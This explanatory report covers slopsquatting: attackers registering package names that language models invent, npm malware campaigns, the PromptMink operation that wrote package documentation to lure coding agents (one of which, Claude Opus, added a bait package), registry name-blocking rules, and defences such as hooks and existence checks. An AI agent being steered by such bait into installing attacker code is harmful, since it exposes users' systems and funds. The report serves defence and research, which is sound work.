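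They still had good reasons to object. The packages gathered much more information than a simple test needed, included no notice that users were part of an experiment, and came from dozens of throwaway accounts. The collection code was on an outside server, so the author could have replaced it at any time. People who installed these packages could not tell the experiment from a real attack.

Durnas writes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Aikido sees malware whose names fit the slopsquatting pattern but can't prove what the attackers intended. In early February 2026, the package unused-imports was still receiving 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests these could come from AI recommendations, old documentation, or other packages that depend on it.

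### The August 2026 campaign

In August 2026 someone published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within about 48 hours. The original report was OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Its title attributes the packages to slopsquatting, but its text says only that they "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, does not report testing whether any model would produce the names, so the link to hallucinations is an inference from how the names look.

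Some of that doubt disappeared as the story spread. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the cautious sentence and attributed it to the researcher Paul McCarty. But the headline of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, presents the link as fact.

Two other security companies analysed the same packages but counted them differently, which is why some reports give a higher total. OpenSourceMalware listed 788 packages. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) counts 789 packages and 865 "artifacts", which apparently include several versions of some packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) counts 846 "components".

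Sonatype does not mention hallucinations. It found that many of the names combined a few recurring terms, such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later"), with other words, and concluded that the attacker had automated part of the process. A program that joins words from a list would produce names like these without a language model. The attacker could also have asked a model to write the list, but that would not mean that models recommend those names to developers.

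A third possibility is that the attacker may have been guessing the names of internal packages at Russian financial companies. OpenSourceMalware noticed references to such companies in the malware, and many of the packages had version numbers beginning with 35. That is unusually high for a new package but would be useful for dependency confusion, where the public copy has to look newer than the internal one. None of the three reports tests this idea.

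Researchers could test the link to hallucinations by asking several models ordinary programming questions about payments. They would then check whether the campaign's names appear in the answers more often than similar names the attacker did not use.

The campaign was dangerous wherever its package names came from. The malicious code ran when a program loaded the packages and did not need an installation script, so npm's July change to installation scripts would not have stopped them. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype reports how many people installed the packages.

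### Attackers who try to attract coding agents

Slopsquatting relies on a model inventing a package name, and the laboratory attacks on coding agents relied on agents guessing a wrong address. Some attackers instead create a package first and then try to make models choose it. In that case, the model gives the correct name of a package that exists.

PromptMink, a campaign aimed at cryptocurrency software, is the clearest example of this approach. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months.

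Some of the packages were bait. They offered functions that cryptocurrency developers might need, and their documentation was full of praise for them. The malicious code was in separate packages that the bait depended on. When npm removed a malicious package, the attackers replaced it and kept the bait, along with any reputation it had built up.

Pezo thinks the documentation may have been written for coding agents rather than people, and gives two examples of agents that used the bait. In January 2026 an agent posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that one of the packages had a function it needed. On 28 February an update to a cryptocurrency trading program added the same package, and the project's records list Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author of the update.

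These examples show that agents used the packages, but not that the documentation persuaded them. It is unclear from the records whether Claude found the package on its own or the developer asked for it. Pezo writes that the packages deceived coding agents more successfully than they deceived human developers, but gives no figures for either group. The malicious code could give attackers access to a user's cryptocurrency, but the report does not mention anyone who lost money.

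The attribution to North Korea is based on similarities in targets, infrastructure and methods. Panther, another security company, confirmed that PromptMink overlaps with a second campaign that researchers attribute to North Korea. In May 2026, Panther found that the attackers were still publishing new packages.

Pezo points out that attackers who target agents can test their bait before they release it, whereas a criminal who writes a deceptive email can't test it on the recipient first. Anyone can ask a public model to choose a package, then change the documentation and ask again.

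A larger operation used similar bait outside the package registries. *AgentBaiting* (2026), by the security company Island, reports about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of them posed as skills or as MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside tools and data). These appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues of AI tools. Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but that total includes the thousands of repositories unrelated to agents.

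If models made fewer mistakes about names, it would help against slopsquatters, who wait for those mistakes, but not against PromptMink's attackers, who baited agents instead. Checking that a package exists would not stop PromptMink's attackers either, because their packages were already in the registry when the agents looked for them.

### How many invented names somebody registers

Individual incidents can't show how common slopsquatting is, because nobody knows how many cases security companies have missed. Churilov made the only systematic count. His five models invented 2,282 names in April 2026. He checked those names in November and found that 25 of them, or 1.1%, had been registered within about six months.

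A higher share of the names had been registered on PyPI (22 of 1,746) than on npm (3 of 536). Of the registrations of names that Churilov had not made public, half came within 89 days of the end of April. The earliest came after 13 days and the latest after 153.

Most of the 25 are hard to classify. One npm package contained malware, and npm had already removed it. Another was a reservation, according to its publisher, and a third was empty. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not open, because he relied on the registries' public records. Anywhere from 1 to 23 of the packages could therefore be malicious, although no known record lists any of the 22 as malware.

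Some of the owners may have had no interest in what models invent. Developers register new packages every day, and an honest developer can choose the same plausible name that a model invented. Researchers and security companies reserve names too. Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had produced, so the count doesn't show whether hallucinated names attract extra registrations.

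The count is also weak evidence that the August campaign did not use hallucinated names. If its names had been common hallucinations, some of the nearly 800 packages should have appeared among the 536 npm names in Churilov's data. But only three of those 536 names were registered after his tests, so there can be very little overlap. The evidence is weak because Churilov's prompts were mostly about popular packages and general programming questions, which were unlikely to produce the names of Russian payment software.

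The risk to users isn't necessarily as low as the rate of 1.1% in six months, because an attacker who registers only one name can choose the one that models give most often. The rate also covers only the names that Churilov's prompts produced.

### Names that used to contain malware

Churilov also found that the models he tested still suggested at least 23 names of packages that had once contained malware. Thirteen were npm names. Before the tests, npm had replaced each of these malicious packages with an empty placeholder, which prevents strangers from registering the name. The other ten were Python names with malware records from before 2026, and their packages no longer exist.

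All 23 malicious packages predate Churilov's tests, but he does not report whether they also predate the release of the models he tested. The attackers may have taken the names from a language model or picked names that people often got wrong. The models could also have learned the same mistakes from human writing, or learned the names from text about the malware itself.

Which explanation is right matters little to users, because the models kept suggesting names that attackers had used even after the registries removed the malware. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. An attacker who could register one again would already know that models suggest it.

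### What happened when a list became public

Researchers who study invented names have to decide whether to publish them. Churilov published his by mistake, which provided a test of the consequences. On 29 April 2026 he privately sent his list of universal hallucinations to PyPI's security team and to Socket. The next day he put the full list in a public code repository and an open research archive.

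He did not notice until 23 July. He removed the list from the visible part of the repository in August, but it remained in the repository's history until 7 November. By then people had downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and a stranger's copy of the repository is still online. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper also printed some of the names.

If publication attracts attackers, somebody should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones. Churilov compared the published names with names that four of the five models had invented, which are almost as common but had never been public. He included only names that had counterparts of similar length and frequency in the other group. He wrote down the plan before checking the registries so that he could not choose the most convenient comparison afterwards.

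None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5. There is no sign that publication led to more registrations, though the results are still compatible with a rise of up to 2.5 points.

An increase of 2.5 points would still be large, because it would more than triple the usual registration rate of about 1%. The experiment can't rule out that publication doubled or tripled the rate. If publication tripled it to 3%, the chance that none of 87 names would be registered is 0.97⁸⁷, or about 7%. If publication doubled it to 2%, the chance is about 17%.

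Churilov also calculated how large an effect a study of this size could reliably detect. With a normal rate of 1%, the rate for published names would have to rise to about 10.5% for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a difference. This is compatible with the 2.5-point limit because the confidence interval uses the study's actual results and the 10.5% calculation does not. The limit is relatively low because no published name was registered and two of the others were.

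In a broader comparison, people registered one of the 104 universal names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). The rates are almost identical, but the interval allows for a rise of up to 4.2 percentage points, a less reassuring limit than in the main comparison. The main comparison left out the one published name that somebody registered because it had no close counterpart in the other group.

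That name was also one of 13 that Churilov had printed in his paper, where more people were likely to see it than in the repository. None of the 91 names that appeared only in the leaked list was registered. One case is far too little evidence that printing a name is riskier. Churilov found that the package was empty, and a curious reader may have registered it.

Another problem is that outsiders could not have registered many of the published names. Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 Python names, and the team told him that its rules left only 41 of them open to registration. If the same proportion applied to the main comparison, only about 30 to 40 of its 87 published names were available. With none of 35 available names registered, the true registration rate could still be as high as about 10%. The same rules may have blocked some of the comparison names, but Churilov did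 not have that information.

Finally, although the list was public, few people seem to have seen it, and Churilov can't tell whether any of them were attackers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a well-known security company announced a ranked list of names on its website.

### Should researchers publish the names?

One argument for publishing the names is that secrecy offers limited protection, because an attacker can easily make a similar list by questioning the same public models. Secrecy also prevents developers from searching their own code for the names and companies from adding them to their filters.

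Publication also lets other researchers check the results, and Churilov's first list contained mistakes. But private review can find mistakes too. When Socket examined the 18 npm names on the list, it found six that attackers could not use, including one that was already a published package.

The main argument against publishing a list is that it saves attackers the money and work of compiling their own. They can also see from it which names are most valuable, and they could claim every available name on it in an afternoon. The researcher can't take the list back, as the surviving copy of Churilov's repository shows.

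Private disclosure avoids these risks only if someone will accept the report, and it does not protect a registry's users if the registry doesn't respond. PyPI's security team and Socket both reviewed Churilov's list. But npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support page directed him to a reward programme that did not suit academic research.

Churilov no longer publishes any invented name that an outsider could register. He publishes his code and overall results, but shares the models' raw answers only with researchers whose identity he has verified. Other experts can therefore check his work without the names becoming public, though he decides who qualifies.

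Eriksen and Lanyado instead claimed the names before writing about them. Once a researcher owns a name, publishing it no longer helps an attacker register it, and developers can look for it in their code. But this is hard to do for thousands of names, and everyone has to trust the new owner. An empty package requires little trust, but PhantomRaven's author collected information from people who had not agreed to take part, which requires much more. Misal and Raj conclude that researchers need clearer common rules about which methods are acceptable.

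The experiment was too small to rule out a doubling or tripling of the risk, so it does not settle the argument. A public list of unclaimed names would still put users in more danger than a private one if even a few attackers read it, and private review provides most of the benefits. The case for publishing a name is much stronger once it has been safely claimed or blocked, because developers then need to find it and remove it from their own instructions.

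## What can package registries do?

A registry can block people from registering an invented name, or remove a malicious package after it has been published. PyPI and npm do both, but they designed most of their blocking rules to stop typosquatting. They usually accept a name that resembles no existing package unless an administrator has already blocked it.

| Measure | PyPI | npm | Effect on an invented name that resembles no real one |
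|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse spelling variants of existing names | Yes | Yes | None |
| Refuse likely typos of popular names | Yes | Yes | None |
| Let an organisation own a prefix | Proposed | Yes | Blocks the name if it falls inside an owned prefix |
| Block individual names | Private list | Placeholder packages | Blocks the name once somebody has identified it |
| Act on malware | Quarantine and removal | Removal | Limits the harm after publication |

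### How a registry checks a new name

PyPI checks a name when somebody first tries to publish under it. A post on kelaenderkoe.pages.dev quotes the source code for these checks. PyPI first checks that the name contains only permitted characters and does not match a Python standard library module. It then compares the name with existing projects and prohibited names, ignoring capitalization and treating dots, dashes and underscores as the same character.

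Next, PyPI removes the punctuation from the name, turns every "l" and "i" into a "1" and every "o" into a "0", and refuses the name if any existing project's name gives the same result. For example, "bloom-filter" and "BloomFilter" both become "b100mf11ter", so PyPI refuses "bloom-filter" while "BloomFilter" exists. Finally, PyPI looks for common typing errors, but only in the names of the 200 projects that others rely on most, so a name one letter away from that of a little-known package can still be available.

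npm also ignores punctuation. Under npm's *New Package Moniker rules*, nobody can publish "reactnative" because "react-native" exists. A further filter compares names more loosely, and npm has not documented how. Pkg Stats' *can-i-publish*, the description of a tool for testing names against this filter, gives an example in which npm rejected a name as too similar to "degit", "pdfkit" and "exit".

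All these checks need an existing name to compare with. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* states that npm can detect and block typosquats but can't detect dependency confusion, because the name of a company's internal package doesn't have to resemble anything on the public registry. Many hallucinated names don't resemble existing package names either, so these checks can miss them.

Stricter rules would catch more names, but they would also block more honest developers. PyPI once considered refusing names too close to those of popular packages. According to *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025), only 18 of the names in an analysis of 40 past attacks were within two edits of their targets, so a two-edit limit would have missed the other 22. The existing rules already block some honest developers. In *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, the owner of a project called nomad-tools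 asks for help because PyPI rejects "nomadtools" as too similar to the name of his own project.

### Blocking individual names

PyPI's administrators can prohibit any name, whether or not it resembles a real one. PyPI's *Common questions* gives the example of "requirements.txt", the name of the file in which many Python projects list the packages they need. A developer who leaves two characters out of the command for installing everything on the list asks PyPI for a package called "requirements.txt" instead. PyPI prohibits the name so that nobody can upload malware under it.

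This closely resembles the case of a hallucinated name that many users receive. The mistake is predictable, and prohibiting one name prevents attackers from exploiting it. But administrators mostly prohibit names after something has gone wrong. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes prohibiting a name as a step that often accompanies the removal of malware.

npm usually deals with a malicious package by removing it and publishing a placeholder under the same name. The text of npm's *security-holder* tells users that the package contained malicious code and that the placeholder protects them in future. Both methods keep the name from another attacker, but they look different to a user. Installing a prohibited PyPI name produces an error, while installing an npm placeholder succeeds and delivers nothing useful. A simple existence check would count the placeholder as a real package.

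Registries can also add placeholders to legitimate packages by mistake. Socket reports that a bug in npm's tools did this to several packages with one-character names and marked the placeholders as the latest versions. The older versions stayed in the registry, and Socket found no public evidence of an attack.

Neither method covers every abandoned name. When an owner deletes a PyPI project, anyone can register its name. Churilov found that the models he tested suggested 15 npm names whose packages had been unpublished, in addition to the 13 whose malware npm had replaced with placeholders. Two of the 15 also had malware records.

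Outsiders can't easily tell which names PyPI has blocked because, as a participant in *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI* points out, its public interfaces don't show that a name is prohibited. A name that somebody has registered without publishing anything also looks absent. Researchers can therefore count the names that do not exist, but they need the registry's help to find out which ones an attacker could register.

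### Prefixes that one organisation owns

npm's scopes, the prefixes that only their owners can publish under, protect even names that look like no existing package, provided that the model puts them in an owned scope. In one of Churilov's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a conversion tool inside the scope of a real database project. An attacker could not have claimed that name.

Scopes don't help when a model invents a package name without one. A model could also invent the scope itself. Every npm user name is also a scope, so an attacker might be able to claim an invented scope by opening an account with that name.

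PyPI has no scopes. *PEP 752*, a proposal to change Python's packaging rules, would let organisations reserve prefixes there. Models often base invented package names on a product's name, and a reserved prefix would block every such name that begins with it. It would have no effect on names made only of general terms.

SLSA (2024), a project that develops security standards for the software supply chain, recommends scopes mainly to protect the names of companies' internal packages. It also lists names "hallucinated" by language models as one source for squatters, and warns that a name alone is a fragile way to identify software.

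### Two reviews of the same list

The only public test of how these rules affect hallucinated names dates from April 2026, when Churilov asked PyPI's security team and Socket to review an earlier version of his list of universal hallucinations. PyPI's team replied that its prohibited names and normalisation rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

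The earlier list had 121 Python names, so about a third were open to registration. PyPI's rules would probably block a smaller share of hallucinated names in general, because the universal names are unusually close to real ones.

Between eight and 41 of the 88 Python names on the corrected list were open to registration. The exact number is unknown because PyPI's team did not say which 41 names it meant, and Churilov has since removed 33 Python names, any number of which may have been among the 41. The two counts therefore can't be added to conclude that 53 of the 104 names on the corrected list are registrable.

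The npm count is easier to apply to the corrected list. Churilov removed two npm names, but Socket had already ruled out both, because one belonged to a published package and the other held a security placeholder. The corrected list still contains Socket's 12 candidates and the four names in Ember's scope. So in spring 2026, between 20 and 53 of the 104 names were available to an attacker. Churilov has asked PyPI for its list but has not published a new estimate.

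### Quarantine and malware reports

Measures against malware depend on what a package does, so they work equally well on packages whose names don't resemble those of real ones. But they take effect only after the attacker has published the package.

PyPI's administrators used to respond to malicious projects mainly by deleting them, which they could rarely reverse. Since August 2024 they have been able to quarantine a project instead. Package managers can't install a quarantined project, and its owner can't change it, while administrators decide whether to clear or remove it. In the first months PyPI quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. Its owner had broken the rules by hiding how the code worked, then corrected the code. Administrators can now also quarantine a single release and leave the rest of the project available.

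PyPI has planned to quarantine packages automatically when enough credible reports arrive, for example from two of the security researchers it has approved. This would help at night and at weekends, since PyPI has only one full-time safety engineer. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that this engineer, a few volunteers and outside researchers dealt with over 2,000 reports of malware in 2025. They resolved 66% of them in four hours or less and 92% in a day or less. These times are measured from the report, and a package that few people install may go unreported for much longer.

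npm also looks for malware itself. npm scans packages for known malicious content and runs them to look for suspicious behaviour. Neither this nor PyPI's system amounts to a review before publication, so the first people to install a new package may do so before anyone has found the malware.

Users sometimes notice a problem before the registry does. In 2025 a spam campaign created more than 250 PyPI accounts and published more than 1,500 projects. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) reports that the first warning came from a user of Claude Sonnet 4, which had recommended a project that did not exist. PyPI calls the case slopsquatting, but its post does not show that the spammers took the project names from a model. PyPI removed the projects and banned new addresses from the email provider the accounts had used.

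Someone who discovers a dangerous name before an attacker registers it may have nowhere to report it. npm's instructions for reporting malware begin with a button on the package's page and ask for the affected version, but an unregistered name has neither. npm's closed mailbox and its reward programme did not fit Churilov's findings either. PyPI's security team did accept and review a list of unregistered names. A warning is most useful at this stage, because blocking the name would prevent the attack.

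### Records of failed installations

A registry can record the name each time someone tries to install a package that does not exist. These records would show which missing packages people and agents request. Surveys of models can't show this because they count the names models produce, not the install commands that are run. The word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation about what such records could reveal.

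A registry could count the requests for each missing name and block the most requested names. Many of the requests would come from typing errors or deleted packages, but blocking those names would still help, because attackers can exploit any name that people request by mistake.

A single error can produce many requests. chris.partridge.tech's *Typosquatting NLTK on PyPI* describes a harmless package named after NLTK, a popular language-processing toolkit, but with two letters swapped. In about seven months, the package recorded 28,839 installations, or roughly 135 a day, from 10,938 internet addresses. Before the name was registered, PyPI would have recorded such attempts as requests for a missing package.

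The same records would be more useful to an attacker than any list obtained from a model, because they would rank names by demand. They could also reveal the names of companies' internal packages, which attackers need for dependency confusion. Publishing only the most popular missing names would still be risky unless the registry had blocked them first.

### Reserving names in bulk

Researchers have reserved PyPI names in bulk before. LWN reports that in July 2018 William Bengston registered about 1,100 names, which he formed by removing the dashes and underscores from the names of popular packages. Anyone who installed one of them got an error. A package with a mistaken name can also install the one the user meant. The Ruby package "bundle", registered in 2011, does nothing except install "bundler", the tool people usually want. According to *Typosquatting in package managers*, "bundle"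 has 8 million downloads.

Correcting a hallucinated name is harder, because there may be no real package that the user meant.

Volunteers have also tried to protect Python users from hallucinated names. *Slopsquatting for the common good* describes how one of them reserved plausible names for the MCP servers that agents use. Other developers objected that the volunteers would have to decide who could use each name for a legitimate project, and that an attacker might trick them into handing one over. One participant, who had tried something similar, said that mass reservation broke PyPI's rules and advised asking its administrators to prohibit the names.

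That advice is sound, because a volunteer has to protect the account that holds the names for as long as anyone might request them, and an attacker who takes over the account gets every name at once. PyPI eventually removed the harmless package with the swapped letters and prohibited its name. The package's author agreed with the decision, because a prohibition doesn't depend on a stranger's account or good intentions.

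The 2024 survey found 205,474 distinct hallucinated names, about a quarter as many as there are packages on PyPI. Blocking them all would prevent honest developers from using many sensible names. But a registry could start by blocking the names that models give most often, because a few names account for a large share of the mentions, at least in Churilov's survey.

A registry could also let people register listed names but have someone inspect each package before anyone can install it. If people registered names at the rate seen in Churilov's data, a list of that size would require roughly one inspection a week. The longer list from 2024 would require about 87, which is a lot for PyPI's small team.

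Any such list needs updating as models change. The model fees for a new survey would be small, so the main expense would be staff time to check the results. Churilov does not report how many of the names from 2024 the newer models he tested still invented, so it is hard to say how quickly a list would become outdated.

### New controls on publishing

Most of the security changes that PyPI and npm made in 2025 and 2026 protect established packages from takeover. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a PyPI rule, in effect since July, that stops an attacker who steals a project's publishing credentials from adding a malicious file to an old version that people trust. PyPI also checks whether the domain behind a maintainer's email address has expired, since a new owner of the domain could use it to reset the maintainer's password.

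A slopsquatter doesn't need to take over anything. The package is new, and the attacker already controls the account that publishes it.

Checks on new accounts are more relevant. Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, writes that PyPI now rejects disposable email addresses. This makes it harder to create accounts in bulk, but one account can publish many packages. The 2025 spam campaign averaged about six per account.

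GitHub, which owns npm, now has its Dependabot tool wait three days by default before proposing newer versions of packages that a project already uses, unless the update fixes a security flaw. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub as saying that most attacks of this type fall within those three days. The delay does not apply when a developer or an agent installs a hallucinated package for the first time.

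Both registries also encourage trusted publishing. A project's owner authorises a build service (which turns source code into finished packages) to publish from a particular repository. The service gets a new short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent one to steal. It can also attach a provenance record that "describes where a file came from", according to PyPI.

An attacker can obtain a valid provenance record without forging anything, by creating a repository and authorising it to publish a package under a hallucinated name. The record correctly shows that the package came from the attacker's repository, but not that the attacker is the publisher the user wanted.

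Provenance helps more when the invented name closely resembles a real package's name, because a developer who knows the real project's repository can see that the record points to a different one. An entirely invented name has no genuine repository to compare with. Rejecting every package without a record isn't practical, because only a little over 50,000 PyPI projects, about 6% of the total, used trusted publishing by 2026. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* notes that npm supported it on only two build services.

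Adebayo reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (2026) that npm's trusted publishing identified an authorised repository by its name rather than its permanent ID. The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that attackers could have exploited through this flaw without stealing credentials. GitHub fixed it on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

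### Code hosts and domain registrars

A code host has even less basis than a package registry for refusing a name. The repository attacks on coding agents combined an ordinary account name with the name of a real project. GitHub can't refuse every repository that has the same name as another, because developers routinely copy projects to their own accounts to work on them.

GitHub could look for new accounts whose names resemble those of well-known organisations. The security company Orca registered misspelled organisation names and, according to *Typosquatting in package managers*, found 158 repositories whose automated workflows already referred to one of these names. But an agent's wrong guess at a repository's owner may look nothing like the real name, so a similarity check could miss it.

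Domain registrars generally sell any available name, and a name that combines a brand with another word can be legitimate. Registrars can suspend a domain after a report of phishing, but an attacker may already have used it by then. A company can buy the most likely names before attackers do. Unit 42's data contained at most 96 unregistered domains per brand on average. If each domain cost $10 a year, 96 would cost about $960 a year. A large bank could easily afford that, but the list would grow with each new model and each new phrasing of the question.

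## What can developers, agent builders and model makers do?

The usual advice, to check that a package exists before installing it, does little against slopsquatting, because any name an attacker has registered passes the check. The check also rejects some correct names, since the name in a Python import statement can differ from the package's name.

Checking that a package name is registered adds almost nothing when a developer installs the package directly, because an unregistered name fails to install anyway. The check is more useful when a model writes the name into a file, such as a project's list of required packages, because the name can then spread before anyone registers it, as react-codeshift did.

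*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that checks names at that point. It is an add-on for two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode. When the agent tries to change a project's package list, YUL looks up each package in the registry. If a package does not exist, YUL blocks the change and tells the agent to use a real one. It also blocks outdated versions. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, YUL accepts the package as long as the agent asks for the newest version. Sharma and colleagues tested YUL only on outdated versions of popular packages, so they did not measure its effect on invented names.

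### Judging a package that already exists

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second layer to the existence check to try to catch squatted names. Its detector extracts package names from a model's code and looks each one up on PyPI. If the name is missing, the detector consults a table of 24 import names that differ from their packages' names and checks the package listed there. If the name exists, a classifier decides whether the package looks suspicious. The classifier uses eight features of the name, such as its length, and two facts from PyPI's records: how many maintainers the package has and whether it links to GitHub.

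Raj and Sahu tested the detector on code that two Llama models wrote for 300 Python requests, 105 of which they had designed to provoke invented package names. The detector checked 823 names and flagged 179, of which 90 were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the models' hallucinations already exist as squats or low-quality lookalikes.

The data do not support that conclusion. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for PIL, the correct import name of the imaging package Pillow. Another 18 were for five other names, each close to the name of a well-known project. Many of these flags were probably false alarms about correct code. Raj and Sahu did not inspect the registered packages one by one and acknowledge that some may be legitimate.

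The table could not prevent the false alarms about PIL, because the detector consults it only when a name is missing from PyPI. Raj and Sahu chose this order because, if the table also applied to registered names, an attacker who registered a module's name would get past the classifier.

Most of the detector's improvement during development came from removing false alarms. The first version gave up on 79% of its test prompts, partly because it mistook ordinary English words for packages. Better extraction reduced this to 57%, and adding the table and updating the classifier's software reduced it to 30%. The test prompts changed between versions, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

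The classifier is also easy to replace. Its two facts from PyPI account for 82% of its decisions, and simply flagging packages that have neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link worked just as well. An attacker could get around that rule by adding a link, though Raj and Sahu did not test this. They also warn that the classifier would flag genuine new packages for months after publication.

When the detector flagged a name, the system asked the model to try again and then passed the request to a larger model. This raised the share of requests that ended with no flagged names from 62% to 76%. The larger model solved only 14 of the 85 requests it received. Raj and Sahu suggest that the two models share errors because both are Llama models, and recommend using a second model from another family. That may help, but the 85 requests were also the hardest in the set, so any model might have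 done poorly on them.

### Safeguards during installation

Other safeguards do not depend on recognizing a suspicious name. This table compares five of them.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Packages that nobody has reviewed | An approved package that later turns malicious | Reviewing requests and updating the list |
| Minimum package age | Malware that somebody discovers during the wait | Malware that nobody notices in time | Slower access to new features and fixes |
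| Lockfile | Unexpected changes to packages already in use | A malicious package that someone adds to the project | Regular, deliberate updates |
| Isolated installation | Access to files and passwords outside the environment | Harm inside it, and code that ends up in the product | Set-up work and restricted access |
| Human approval | Names that a person recognizes as wrong | Plausible names, and requests approved out of habit | Time and interruptions |

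An approved list is the strongest of these defenses against slopsquatting, provided somebody reviews each package before adding it. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of popular packages more effective than one that includes the whole registry, but they call it blunt and say it needs constant checking. A list of the 20,000 most popular Python packages would leave out about 98% of PyPI, including many that developers have good reasons to use.

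A minimum age for packages gives other people time to find malware. PyPI handles most malware reports within a day, so waiting even a few days would help if somebody reports the package. The wait should apply to every new release as well as to new packages. Otherwise an attacker could publish a harmless package, let it age, and add the malicious code later.

Waiting conflicts with the advice to use the newest version. Old versions often have known flaws. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it added the package they were testing, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. YUL moved more than 90% of the outdated choices to the latest release. But an agent that always takes the latest release may install a hijacked one minutes after an attacker publishes it. One compromise is to wait before adding an unfamiliar package or an ordinary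 update, but to install security fixes for existing packages immediately.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a digital fingerprint of each file, so that later installations produce the same result. If an agent adds a squatted package, the lockfile records that too, and colleagues who use the file install the same malware. Lockfiles are more useful on a build server that installs only what they list, because a new package can then be added only by changing the lockfile, and somebody can review that change.

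Installing packages in an isolated container or virtual machine, with no access to the developer's files and passwords, limits the damage from a malicious package whether or not anyone recognizes it. But the environment usually needs internet access to download packages, and it may contain credentials that the agent uses. If the package becomes part of the finished program, its code will eventually run outside the isolated environment.

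Human approval works only if the person can judge the package name. A developer who asked a model because they didn't know which package to use may not notice that the suggestion is wrong. The approval request is more useful if it shows when the package first appeared, who published it and how many people use it.

### What coding agents do by default

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor's command-line agent. None automatically checked whether a package existed, came from a trustworthy source or was a version with known flaws. All four left these checks to the model's judgement or to a person.

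Claude Code shows each command and asks the user to approve it. Bagmar and Saraf ran the other three products with settings that skip approval, so the experiment does not show how often they ask by default.

The researchers gave the agents ordinary-looking projects with misleading installation instructions. The agents corrected obvious misspellings in nearly every run, but sometimes accepted names that lacked only a hyphen. They installed packages from untrusted registries in most configurations. The test did not include names that the models had invented. Skill at correcting typos probably doesn't help much with those, because many don't resemble any real package.

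The results depended on the product as well as the model, so a developer can't judge an agent's safety from the model's name alone. With the same model, one product caught all ten attempts to use an untrusted registry on the local machine, while another caught 9 of 30. When the registry was on an outside website, the first product caught none of ten attempts and the second caught all ten.

Security instructions helped only with the problem they mentioned. When Bagmar and Saraf told an agent to consider package versions, it caught vulnerable versions in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. They report that an automatic check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of the gap. To catch a squatted name, such a check would need to do more than confirm that the package exists.

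Agent builders can add these checks through hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points as an agent works, such as before each command. The model can't skip a hook the way it can ignore an instruction in its prompt. A company could use a hook to enforce its approved list or a minimum package age, but the hook would have to cover every way of adding a package. YUL, for example, allows installation commands that don't specify a version, because the package manager will fetch the newest version.

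Agents also look up some kinds of software more reliably than others. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, both agents usually added Python and JavaScript packages with commands that check the registry. But they wrote every version from memory for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automating work on GitHub. A reference to one of these steps includes the repository owner's name, so a wrong guess could lead to a stranger's code. The study did not measure how often agents got the owner wrong, and its tasks involved very popular steps that models are likely to name correctly. Making the agent search first would reduce the risk, as it did when agents looked for repositories to clone.

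### Early attempts to improve the model

Model makers can try to stop models from inventing package names at all. In their 2024 survey, Spracklen and colleagues tested three approaches on two small open models, DeepSeek 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. The table shows the share of package names that did not exist.

| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
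| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three together | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Retrieval means finding relevant information and adding it to the prompt. The researchers had a model write questions that each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages could help answer. For every request, they added the five closest matches to the prompt. This gave the model some real package names to choose from, but it could still invent others.

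In self-checking, the model answered a second question about whether the packages it had named were valid. If it answered no, it tried again without them, up to five times. This barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call every name valid.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. The researchers used 560,000 of the models' earlier answers, after removing those with invented packages. Fine-tuning produced the largest improvement but made the models worse at programming. On the HumanEval programming test, the share of problems that DeepSeek solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's share fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

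*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later retested the fine-tuned models under different settings. DeepSeek again lost about 27 percentage points, but CodeLlama lost 14, falling from 18.3% to 4.3%. Fine-tuning may therefore have harmed CodeLlama much more than the original test suggested.

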